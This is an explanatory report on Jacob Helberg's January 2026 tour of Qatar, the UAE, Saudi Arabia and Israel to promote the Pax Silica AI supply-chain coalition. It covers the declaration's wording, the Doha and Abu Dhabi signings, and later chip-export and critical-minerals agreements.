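# Jacob Helberg's January 2026 tour of the Gulf and Israel for Pax Silica

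## What is Pax Silica, and why did Helberg take it to the Middle East?

In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, toured Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Israel to promote Pax Silica, a US-led coalition focused on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI). Qatar signed the coalition's declaration on January 12 and the UAE on January 14, but Saudi Arabia did not sign. Israel, a member since December 2025, agreed on a further statement with the United States in Jerusalem on January 16.

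Pax Silica began at a summit that the State Department hosted in Washington on December 12, 2025. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Governments join by signing a statement of shared principles, the Pax Silica Declaration. The name combines *pax*, Latin for peace, with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for computer chips, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025).

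Seven governments signed at the summit. Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth to sign, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), a notice for an event with Helberg later that January. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology policy think tank.

### Why Washington wants other suppliers

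China dominates the supply of many critical minerals, which are minerals that technology or defence depends on and whose supply another country could cut off. These include the rare earths, a group of metals used in military and electronic equipment. The Korea Times linked the launch of Pax Silica to growing concern over China's dominance and to President Donald Trump's push for American "AI dominance".

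A manufacturer with only one source of supply runs two risks. The source may fail, through an accident or a war, or the government that controls it may threaten to close it to win an unrelated concession. Helberg called these risks "single points of failure" and "coercive dependencies" on January 5, 2026, a week before he reached Doha, in an online briefing organised through the State Department's media hub in Brussels. He told the journalists that the existing geography of the supply chain was "starting to crumble under the weight of overconcentration" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing*, 2026).

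Price is also part of the problem. Mines and refineries take years to build, and a state-backed competitor with more capacity than its home market needs can sell abroad so cheaply that a new plant never earns back its cost. Private investors who foresee this stay away. This is why the declaration refers to overcapacity and dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices.

Washington also wants to slow China down. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in August that the United States, by pressing countries to choose sides, hoped to deprive China of resources in the race to build the most sophisticated AI. But American policy has not been consistent on this point. While trying to buy less from China, Washington has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to export some of them there. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*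 reports that Helberg defended this decision in December 2025 as part of an effort to keep the American lead in innovation and spread the technology worldwide.

### Who signed in December 2025

The seven original signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. On January 5 Helberg named a speciality for each of America's six partners: advanced manufacturing for Japan, chip fabrication for South Korea, logistics for Singapore, cybersecurity and chip design for Israel, minerals for Australia, and research for the UK, where the AI company DeepMind was founded.

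The Netherlands and the UAE also took part in the summit but did not sign. Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, sent guests.

Some accounts wrongly list the UAE as a founding signatory of Pax Silica. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* names both the UAE and the Netherlands as founding signatories, and *Pax Silica*, a critical commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), also includes the UAE. The Korea Times reported from Washington at the time of the launch that the two countries had participated without joining the declaration. Helberg drew the same distinction in his January briefing, where he named the signatories first and then added "the participation of the Netherlands, the UAE, and Taiwan". The UAE first signed in Abu Dhabi,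 a month after the launch, and its signature was one of two that the tour produced.

The UK signed on December 12, 2025, as one of the first seven countries to do so. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, an opinion piece by a journalist who once advised the former Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, wrongly gives the date as December 11 and the number as 14. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025) lists the UK among the governments that signed at the start of the December 12 meeting, and includes a photograph of the Japanese delegate beside a British representative. The Australian government published the same date and the same seven names. On December 11, the eve of the summit, Japan and the United States signed a separate two-country statement. Howell lists 14 members besides the United States for May 2026, so he seems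 to have mistaken the later members for the original signatories.

### What a signatory agrees to

The declaration has twelve short paragraphs. The full text is in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) and *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

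The signatories hold that their economic security depends on reliable supply chains and that AI will transform their economies. They would like to work together on software, frontier foundation models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems), communications networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, mineral refining and processing, and energy. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

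In plain terms, a government that signs expresses the intention to:

- reduce "excessive dependencies" and find suppliers that keep to fair market practices;
- work with the other signatories against "non-market practices", including overcapacity and dumping;
- cooperate in enforcing the rules by which each country protects sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control";
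- strengthen investment security, which in practice means checking foreign investments for risks to national security;
- build trusted information networks, a term that covers fibre-optic cables and data centres.

In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of new AI technology, from chips to software. This is probably the most valuable sentence in the document for a Gulf state that wants American chips, but it only commits the signatories to try. The document doesn't define "trusted partner" or include a procedure for deciding who qualifies.

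The rest of the declaration is worded just as cautiously. Its verbs are "affirm", "recognize", "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend". It contains no sum of money, deadline, supervising body, way of settling disputes or clause on legal force. The Australian department calls it an "agreement to partner", which sounds weightier than it is. Australian Mining, a trade magazine, described it as non-binding in the week after the summit, and that fits the wording. A signatory that did nothing would break no legal obligation under it. Howell reports that when the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked in January 2026 whether the UK government would fund the initiative, the Foreign Office replied that the UK had signed and that "no financial contribution has been made".

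The declaration neither grants nor waives export licences, which are the US government's permission to sell controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, to foreign buyers. The Biden administration had planned to ration AI chips by country under its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, called Pax Silica a "volte-face" from that rule because it starts from access for partners, and noted in March that the offer did not yet come with licensing requirements.

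The declaration does not name China. Another version, which NE Global printed in December as the complete declaration, alludes to it more directly. In that version, the signatories want to reduce "coercive" dependencies, where the official copies have "excessive" ones. The overcapacity is "state-backed". The threat to sensitive technology comes from "countries or entities of concern", a phrase close to the one American officials use for rivals such as China, and the signatories seek to build "only" trusted networks, free from such countries' control. An additional paragraph near the beginning praises Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. This version's origin is unclear, though it may be an earlier draft. The copies published by the Japanese and Australian governments have the milder wording and differ only slightly: the Japanese one has "enhancing investment security" where the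 Australian one has "cooperating on investment security". The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a copy from September 2026, matches the Japanese text, so Washington was still offering new members essentially the launch document that autumn.

The milder wording matters to a country with large Chinese business interests, because its government could sign the text and keep trading with China without contradicting it. Helberg at first encouraged that reading. At the Hudson Institute on January 29, less than two weeks after the tour was scheduled to end, he said he was not interested in a "purity test". Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that a government that applied one to all its partners would soon "run out of friends".

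The American position hardened over the summer. In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American text from June on expanding access to AI. Outlook Business' *China or US* quotes the draft as calling signature of the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The draft also said that signatories could not belong to conflicting initiatives, according to the Taipei Times, which named Kazakhstan as the only country then known to have joined both camps. The State Department declined to comment on the leak, so the draft is evidence of what officials were preparing, not of a settled rule. Sending the letter would not turn the non-binding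 declaration into a treaty, but it could still carry weight, because Washington decides who receives export licences and could hold a second membership against an applicant.

Qatar and the UAE thus signed under the lenient reading. Washington later wanted much more from signatories than the text stated. CEPA had pointed to the underlying weakness in January 2026, calling the criteria for participants unclear and the commitments to action vague.

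### Jacob Helberg

Helberg took office in October 2025, two months before he chaired the summit. He had previously worked at Google on policy against disinformation and foreign interference, and from 2023 to 2025 he was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military and intelligence contracts. He also served on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

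Helberg set out his views on China long before Pax Silica, in his 2021 book *The Wires of War*. As Bean summarises it in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, the book divides technological conflict into two halves. The "front-end" is the contest over information and disinformation online, where Russia and Iran are also adversaries. The "back-end" is the technology itself, meaning advanced compute, AI, and the tools and supply chains behind them. Helberg holds that the contest with China over the back-end has the higher stakes and will do most to shape the geopolitical future. Pax Silica is recognisably a back-end project, and its declaration lists much the same fields as that half of the book.

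Helberg's business connections have drawn criticism. In 2023 he founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which Howell calls a lobby group and whose sponsors include Palantir, Google and Nvidia. All three sell products that the coalition's members might buy as they build up their AI industries. It is reasonable to keep this in mind when Helberg speaks of "trusted" technology, but the sponsorship is not evidence that these companies shaped the declaration.

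### The case for Gulf members

On January 5 Helberg said almost nothing about the Gulf. He did not mention Qatar, and the UAE came up once, in the list of countries that had attended the summit without signing. Most of the questions came from journalists interested in European regulation. But he did set out a general theory of who belongs in the coalition, and the Gulf states fit it rather well.

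The theory is that the AI boom raises demand at every layer of the supply chain, for minerals, electricity, factories and buildings as well as for software. The profits will therefore reach countries that mine, refine, manufacture or generate power, as well as the companies that develop large language models. This gives countries without a leading AI laboratory a reason to join. The coalition also has a reason to want them, since weakness in any layer makes the whole chain less secure. Helberg said that Pax Silica was the first time countries were organising "around compute, silicon, and energy", and that it needed a diverse set of partners with particular strengths. For 2026 he planned "investment pipelines" for mineral projects, chip factories and computing centres.

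A week later he applied this to the Gulf. In an interview published on January 11, the day before the Doha signing, he called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities" (Reuters, *Qatar and UAE to join US-led effort to bolster technology supply chain*, 2026). He said it differed from traditional alliances because membership depended on a country's industrial strengths and its companies.

Reuters did not quote Helberg on which capabilities Qatar and the UAE would bring, but energy and capital are the obvious two. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and both states hope to attract AI companies with cheap power. Both governments also own very large investment funds, and a plan for investment pipelines needs investors. Neither country is a major chipmaker, but they meet Helberg's test through their energy and capital.

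The test also settles whether members have to be democracies. Howell traces the thinking behind Pax Silica to an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, deny key resources to adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported the strategy. Howell calls the democratic framing hypocritical, noting that Qatar and the UAE are "sheikhdoms". This objection would be strong against Amodei's version but is weaker against Helberg's, because Helberg's coalition is based on capabilities rather than on how its members govern themselves, and its declaration never uses the word "democracy". Howell also offers no evidence that Helberg took the idea from the essay.

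Helberg also had an argument for the Gulf governments. He hoped membership would speed up the region's move from dependence on energy exports to a more varied economy built on technology. He told Reuters that for Qatar and the UAE, membership marked a shift from a "hydrocarbon-centric security architecture" to "silicon statecraft". The two states' ties with Washington had rested for decades largely on oil, gas and American military protection, and Helberg was proposing technology as the new foundation. The slogan somewhat overstates the change. The electricity and money that attract AI companies to the Gulf still come largely from oil and gas, so in the near term silicon statecraft would be a new use for hydrocarbon wealth.

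Competition with China gave Washington another motive, which Helberg did not mention in Reuters' account of the interview. The Carnegie Endowment noted American concern that traditional allies such as the UAE were increasingly working with China on AI, and judged that American technology had less and less time to offer a credible alternative. A Gulf state that builds its data centres on American chips and software is harder for Chinese suppliers to win over later. Reuters also saw the expansion as a way to bring Israel and Gulf states into a single technological framework, and Helberg made larger claims about this during the trip.

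Helberg also said the declaration "isn't just a diplomatic communiqué" but an "operational document for a new economic security consensus". However, the text contains no operation that anyone has to carry out, so it makes better sense as a statement of plans. He told Reuters that in 2026 the group would concentrate on adding members, building strategic projects to secure supply chains, and coordinating policies to protect infrastructure and technology. Two new signatures in January would advance the first aim and leave the other two for later.

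### The itinerary

The State Department announced that Helberg would visit Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE on a trip lasting until January 18, according to *US economic envoy begins trip to Israel, Gulf states* by JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs. In the UAE, he would lead the American delegation to the eleventh Economic Policy Dialogue, a recurring meeting on trade and investment that the two governments started in 2012. The department also mentioned bilateral meetings and other events but didn't specify them.

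| Date in January 2026 | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Doha | Qatar signs the Pax Silica Declaration |
| 13 to 15 | Riyadh | Future Minerals Forum, a conference hosted by the Saudi government |
| 14 and 15 | Abu Dhabi | The UAE signs the declaration on January 14; Economic Policy Dialogue |
| 16 | Jerusalem | The United States and Israel conclude a bilateral statement |
| 18 | | Announced end of the trip |

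On January 11, Reuters expected Qatar to sign on January 12 and the UAE on January 15. Qatar signed on schedule, but the UAE signed a day early, on January 14, so some articles published before the event give the wrong date for the Abu Dhabi signing.

The announcement, as JNS reported it, did not date the four individual stops. The dates in the table are for signings and meetings, so they do not show when Helberg arrived or left. The timing of the Saudi stop is the least clear, because the minerals forum overlapped with both days in Abu Dhabi and its dates alone do not show when he was in Riyadh.

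## What did Qatar sign in Doha, and what followed?

Qatar joined Pax Silica on January 12, 2026, when Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, its Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs, signed the declaration with Helberg in Doha. The declaration did not promise Qatar chips or money. More substantial agreements came ten months later, on November 23, when Qatar and the United States signed an AI partnership and a memorandum on critical minerals in Washington, and the US Department of Commerce announced it would allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. The link between those agreements and the January signing is fairly weak.

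### The day in Doha

Qatar became the eighth signatory of the Pax Silica declaration, joining the seven governments that had signed in December. The fullest report of the ceremony is Qatar News Agency's *Qatar, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration to Strengthen Cooperation in Advanced Technologies*, though its headline makes the declaration look like an agreement between two countries.

Helberg also met Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, Qatar's prime minister and foreign minister, that day. They discussed relations between the two countries and "a host of topics of common interest", according to *Prime Minister, Minister of Foreign Affairs Meets US Undersecretary of State* (2026), a notice from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two-sentence notice doesn't mention Pax Silica, so it is evidence that Helberg had access to the top of the government, but not that the two men decided anything.

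Al Sayed met separately with Ben Black, the chief executive of the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that finances projects abroad. The agency is one possible source of the American share of the joint investments Helberg was promising. Qatar News Agency reported only that the two men reviewed existing cooperation and explored ways to expand investment, and it named no project.

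Helberg ended his speech by inviting Qatar to a ministerial meeting on critical minerals in Washington.

### How the two governments described the signing

The American account was grander. The State Department called Qatar "an indispensable partner" that would be among the nations driving the next stage of global growth, according to a statement quoted in The Peninsula's *US says Qatar to play central role in AI-era economic order* (2026). Helberg said at the ceremony that "the currency of geopolitical power has changed" and that sovereignty now depended on secure AI supply chains as well as borders. He treated the signing as a turning point for the whole region and said it proved the Gulf was ready to play a central role.

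Qatari officials mostly kept to technology and trade. Al Sayed said the declaration opened new horizons for cooperation in AI, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and secure supply chains. He also mentioned benefits for the US, including more resilient supply chains and growth for American companies operating in Qatar. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026) has the same emphasis, although its English text mistakenly calls Helberg "Jacob Heilbrunn".

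The accounts differ most over Israel. Helberg saw the initiative as a way to bring Israel and the Gulf states into one technology-based economic framework, according to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026). American officials also hoped to promote regional integration through new trade routes, such as the planned India–Middle East–Europe Corridor. The Qatari accounts mention none of this. Qatar News Agency and the commerce ministry both describe the other partners only by region, without identifying Israel as a member, probably because Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel. Helberg may also have been tactful at the ceremony, since neither Qatar News Agency nor The Peninsula quotes him on Israel there.

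The two reports also differ, to a lesser degree, over China. According to The Peninsula, Helberg wanted a future without "coercive powers" that could use supply chains as a weapon, presumably meaning China, though he didn't name it. Qatar News Agency left the remark out. The omission may mean little, since any summary leaves something out, but it suits a government that sells gas to China.

The Peninsula also has the more specific version of what Helberg promised. He said the two countries would immediately begin work on joint investments in three fields:

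- critical minerals in Africa and other third markets, through platforms such as TechMet, a minerals investment company;
- logistics, including new strategic corridors in key locations worldwide;
- AI joint ventures to build data centres and expand computing capacity.

Qatar News Agency lists the same fields but doesn't mention TechMet or an immediate start. Neither report includes a sum of money, a site or a completion date, so all of this depended on Helberg's word.

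### What Qatar brings and what it wanted

Qatar's main asset is natural gas. It is one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Gas income funds the Qatar Investment Authority, the state's sovereign wealth fund, which invests abroad. Helberg said in Doha that he was gathering nations with "the capital, the industrial capacity, and the strategic will", and Qatar's strongest claim is the capital. Judging by Helberg's reference to Africa, its part in the minerals plan would also be largely financial.

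Qatar has some AI infrastructure of its own. Al Sayed said cloud computing centres launched by US companies had helped make Qatar one of the region's most advanced digital hubs. He also described the Qatar AI Initiative (QAI) as a national platform for innovation and cooperation in AI. By November the US Department of Commerce was describing QAI as Qatar's national AI company and had set aside chips for it.

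In return, Qatari officials wanted help becoming a regional and international hub for advanced technology. They tied membership to Qatar National Vision 2030, the state's long-term development plan, and to a national strategy for 2024 to 2030 that aims for a competitive digital economy. They expected new partnerships in semiconductors, advanced computing and cybersecurity, which would make the economy less dependent on gas. Al Sayed said he hoped for "tangible and practical outcomes".

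There is little independent analysis of Qatar's motives. The New Arab cites unnamed analysts and Gulf media, who mention access to technology partnerships, investment channels and policy coordination as Qatar and the UAE try to diversify. These reasons are close to the official ones. The article adds that membership places both states more firmly within American-led discussions on how to govern technology and secure supply chains. This is a plausible motive for a small state that needs American permission to buy the best chips, especially as signing required little of Qatar.

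### The gas trade with China

China is one of Qatar's major gas customers. About a fifth of the world's LNG trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2024, most of it from Qatar, according to US government estimates cited in IANS's *US, Qatar sign minerals pact, back free passage through Hormuz* (2026). China, India and South Korea together received 52 per cent of that LNG. This figure combines three buyers and includes LNG from other exporters, so it doesn't show how much Qatar sold to China.

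Signing the declaration did not oblige Qatar to reduce these sales. The text mainly addresses members' dependence on unreliable suppliers, whereas China is a buyer of Qatar's gas. South Korea, a founding signatory, also buys gas shipped through the same strait. Qatar's sales to China do give it a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Beijing.

The Strait of Hormuz is arguably a bigger weakness for the coalition. Helberg wants to remove single points of failure from the supply chain, yet Qatar's LNG leaves the Gulf through this one narrow channel. On November 17, 2026, Qatar's foreign ministry spokesperson, Majed Al Ansari, warned that escalation in the Gulf threatened navigation and the global economy. Qatar can burn its own gas to power data centres at home without using the strait, but much of the export income behind its investments depends on ships passing through it.

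### The November 2026 agreements

Qatar and the United States hold recurring talks on their relations, called the Strategic Dialogue. The seventh session took place in Washington on December 17, 2025, five days after the launch of Pax Silica, according to the *Joint Statement on the Seventh Qatar -United States Strategic Dialogue* (2025) from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Sheikh Mohammed and Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, chaired the eighth in Washington on November 23, 2026.

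At the eighth session, the two sides signed an "artificial intelligence acceleration partnership" and a memorandum of understanding on critical minerals processing, according to Gulf Times' *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs, US Secretary of State* (2026). Other reports, including IANS's, mention a critical minerals framework instead. This is probably the same document, since each report describes only one minerals agreement.

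Al Sayed and Helberg are again the most likely signatories. They chaired the dialogue's session on trade and investment together, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar, US stress importance of advancing economic partnership* (2026), and Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026) includes a photograph of the two men. The caption identifies them, but not as signatories, and the Gulf Times article lists the delegates without naming who signed.

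#### Critical minerals

The minerals agreement is meant to secure and diversify the supply of rare earths and encourage joint investment in mining, according to Arab News. Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026) adds that the two countries will align their national strategies for diversifying supply. IANS notes that the governments' joint statement did not include the framework's text, identify individual projects or announce any funding. *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes Qatar as the latest country in the region to enter such a framework with Washington, so the agreement was part of a wider American campaign.

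#### AI and chips

The AI partnership is meant to ease access to advanced technology, promote investment in both directions and strengthen ties between private companies, according to Arab News.

The firm numbers come from a U.S. Department of Commerce announcement made the same day, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The department agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI and up to 200,000 for data centres run by US companies.

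The deal's security conditions cover physical access to the chips and remote access, which matters because a customer can use a chip over a network without entering the building. The deal also includes "Know Your Customer" rules, which generally require a supplier to check who its clients are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even the low end of that estimate would exceed all trade between the two countries in 2025, which Al Sayed put at just over $7 billion at the economic session. However, 300,000 chips is a maximum, and the announcement doesn't give the number that Qatar and the American companies have ordered. The promise to authorise exports also doesn't guarantee delivery.

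It is unclear whether the Commerce Department's deal and the "acceleration partnership" are one agreement or two. Both are AI partnerships between the same governments, announced on the same day, which suggests they are at least closely connected. But the department doesn't use the Qatari name, and its announcement doesn't mention the investment and business ties that Arab News lists among the partnership's aims.

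The Gulf Times refers to more than $240 billion in economic deals, and the Commerce Department refers to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. Both of these much larger figures date from President Trump's dealings with Qatar in May 2025, not from the November meeting.

### Did the January signing lead to these agreements?

The Commerce Department's announcement of the chip deal doesn't mention Pax Silica. It says the deal follows Trump's agreement with Qatar in May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed, and compares the deal's security requirements to those in earlier deals with other countries in the region.

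The case for a connection is stronger for minerals. In Doha, Helberg had promised cooperation on them, and at the November dialogue the United States welcomed Qatar's signing of the declaration. He had also said, at a technology show in Las Vegas on January 8, 2026, that the United States had signed critical minerals agreements with more than a dozen countries through Pax Silica, according to Perez, a reporter for the technology site MeriTalk. But only six countries besides the United States had signed the declaration by then, so at least half of those minerals partners were not signatories. Qatar could presumably have obtained a minerals agreement without joining.

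At the economic session in November, Al Sayed gave Pax Silica more credit, praising the "tangible progress" achieved under it, though the Gulf Times report of his remarks includes no example. Membership may well have helped Qatar by marking it as a trusted partner and giving Al Sayed a regular counterpart in Helberg. Of the investments Helberg said would begin immediately, data centres had the clearest American backing by the end of November, and that backing came from a Commerce Department decision on exports. The minerals framework still had no announced project, through TechMet or anyone else.

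## What did the UAE agree to in Abu Dhabi?

The UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration on January 14, 2026, and held its eleventh Economic Policy Dialogue with the United States the next day. Signing committed it only to the declaration's general aims. Most of the dialogue's long joint statement restates older promises or lists subjects the two sides discussed. Its largest figure, a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, dates from March 2025.

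### The signing

Saeed Al Hajeri, a Minister of State in the UAE's foreign ministry, signed the Pax Silica declaration with Helberg at the Zayed National Museum in Abu Dhabi. The UAE became the ninth signatory, the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026) reported. The guests included the foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, and the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration*. The president of the council, which promotes trade between the two countries, also attended.

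Helberg said the 20th century had run on "oil and steel" and the 21st ran on compute and the minerals that feed it. On X, he wrote that the two countries were "moving beyond the traditional dynamics of buyer and seller". He also invited Al Hajeri to the February 4 minerals meeting in Washington.

Al Hajeri said membership gave the UAE a seat at the table, access to technology "that a lot of countries do not have", and confirmation that it was a trusted partner, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*. He also expected the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to approve Emirati investments faster, but the declaration does not promise this.

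Neither The National's report nor one by the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 explains why the UAE attended that launch without signing. Al Hajeri said his country was among the first invited to join, according to Dubai Eye. If so, Washington probably didn't cause the delay. The two governments may have waited for Helberg's visit so they could hold a ceremony the day before the dialogue.

Emirati officials have said more about why the UAE joined at all. A later speech, published by the UAE Embassy in Washington, gives the country's commitment to securing advanced technology as the reason. It also compares joining to the UAE's departure from OPEC, the oil producers' group, after nearly 60 years. Both are meant to show that the country is preparing for life after oil. This fits Helberg's talk of "silicon statecraft" but doesn't explain the timing.

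### What the joint statement contains

Helberg and Al Hajeri co-chaired the Economic Policy Dialogue on January 15. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the results 11 days later in the *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026).

Al Hajeri had also chaired the previous session, in November 2023, under the Biden administration. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Tenth U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2023) is a useful baseline for what had changed by the new session.

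| Subject | What the two sides did in January 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica membership | Noted that the UAE had joined the day before | New |
| Cooperation with India and Israel | Agreed to explore work on energy security, critical minerals and water | New agreement, but only to explore |
| Illicit finance | Looked forward to a new framework with the US Treasury in 2026 | New since 2023, but not yet launched |
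| Minerals projects in third countries | Talked about coordinating investment | Only discussed |
| Putting Pax Silica into operation | Talked about how to do it | Only discussed |
| Trade barriers | Talked about efforts to reduce them | Only discussed |
| Science and Technology Agreement | Discussed a proposal from 2023 | Discussed again, not signed |
| India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor | Repeated their support | Restated |
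| US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership | Repeated their support for the May 2025 agreement | Restated |
| $1.4 trillion investment pledge | Repeated the UAE's commitment | Restated |

The statement uses the word "agreed" only once, where Helberg and Al Hajeri agreed to "explore potential areas of cooperation" within I2U2, a group made up of India, Israel, the United States and the UAE. Elsewhere the delegations "discussed", "reviewed", "reiterated" or "reaffirmed". This wording is normal for a regular meeting between friendly governments, but it means the dialogue created few commitments that anyone could later check.

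The two governments' priorities changed more than their commitments between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, shortly before the UAE hosted the UN climate conference, they stressed climate change and a "balanced energy transition". In 2026 they promoted "global energy abundance" and cooperation on AI. But Biden's officials had already encouraged the UAE in 2023 to sign a Joint Statement on Cooperation on Global Supply Chains, so Helberg was pursuing a fairly similar aim when he got a different text signed.

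#### Minerals in third countries

The delegations discussed coordinating their investments in critical minerals projects outside both countries. The UAE would presumably contribute capital, as Qatar would under the plan Helberg had described in Doha. Coordination could help if, for example, one government's fund financed a mine and the other's financed the refinery the mine needed. It could also stop the two governments from bidding against each other.

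The statement doesn't describe any such arrangement or specify a project, mineral, host country or sum of money. It is vaguer than what Helberg had promised in Doha, but both governments approved its wording, whereas the Doha promises came from his speech.

#### Putting Pax Silica into operation

Helberg and Al Hajeri also discussed how to "operationalize" the declaration. The statement links the UAE's role to investment, infrastructure and international partnerships but does not assign the country a task.

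In February G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system for tracking American chips, as a model for other Pax Silica countries. In June Al Hajeri led a delegation to the second Pax Silica summit in Washington, where the UAE signed the AI Opportunity Statement, the separate American text on access to AI. Its signatories agreed to do joint research on energy infrastructure and critical minerals, and to explore exporting AI technology together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

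That article mistakenly treats the 35 signatories of the June text as members of Pax Silica. It also reports that Bahrain signed the text although it had not been admitted to the coalition.

Al Hajeri described Pax Silica at the time as "a practical framework" for turning ambition into reality, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The ministry's account mentions investments and shared projects but doesn't identify any that the coalition had produced.

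#### The corridor to Europe

The India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor (IMEC) is a planned trade route. Ships would carry goods from India to the Gulf, trains would take them across the Arabian Peninsula to Israel, and other ships would take them on to Europe. The US and the UAE had backed the plan before, and their January statement put particular emphasis on port and rail capacity. India Tribune's *US, UAE back India corridor, expand AI ties* led with the corridor, but the statement only renewed the two governments' endorsement, without new money or a construction date.

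The statement covers the corridor and Pax Silica together, under the heading "Pax Silica and Connectivity". The two are connected because minerals and equipment for the AI supply chain have to be transported. The declaration mentions transport logistics only in general terms, so signing it did not commit the UAE to building any part of this route.

#### Illicit finance and science

Illicit finance covers money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. American and Emirati officials already had a working group on the first two, which met for the second time during the 2023 dialogue. In January 2026 they expected to launch a "Treasury Engagement Framework" later that year. The statement doesn't explain what the framework would add to the existing meetings. It mentions closer coordination on sanctions, but the working group had also discussed sanctions in 2023.

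The Science and Technology Agreement had made less progress and was still only a proposal more than two years after the United States put it forward in 2023. American agreements of this type typically provide for jointly funded research, shared research centres, and scientific and educational exchanges, according to Middle East AI News' *US-UAE Science & Technology Agreement back on the table* (2026). The delegations also discussed joint research in quantum computing, genomics and space exploration, and a signed agreement could give that work a formal basis. However, universities and companies in both countries were already working together without one.

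### The trade figures

Al Hajeri said that non-oil trade between the two countries was worth more than $38 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it reached $19.3 billion, 3.4 per cent more than a year earlier. The statement's phrase "impressive strides" is generous, since trade at that pace would total $38.6 billion for the year, close to the 2024 figure.

Total trade in 2025 was $39 billion, according to *Economic Cooperation*, a UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs page on relations with the United States. This later figure supports the same conclusion, but the comparison is only approximate because the earlier figures leave out oil.

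The same page lists an American trade surplus of $23.8 billion, so the United States sold the UAE about $31.4 billion of goods and bought about $7.6 billion. Trump often treats trade deficits as evidence that another country is taking advantage of the United States. The UAE can present itself as the opposite case, which helps explain why the joint statement highlights the surplus.

### The $1.4 trillion pledge

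The UAE made the pledge in March 2025, after its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, met Trump in Washington. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) describes it as a ten-year "investment framework". A White House fact sheet from May 2025, about $200 billion of other deals, already called the money "previously committed". The January 2026 statement repeats the commitment but says the UAE will invest "over the next decade", which reads as though the ten years were starting again.

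Spread evenly over ten years, $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, more than three and a half times the non-oil trade between the two countries in 2024.

However, investment isn't counted as trade. Trade is the value of what the two countries sell to each other in a given period, while investment is money spent on assets such as factories, data centres or shares in companies. If an Emirati fund buys $1 billion of shares in an American company, investment rises but trade doesn't change. Comparing the pledge with trade shows how large the pledge is, but low trade wouldn't prove that the UAE had broken it.

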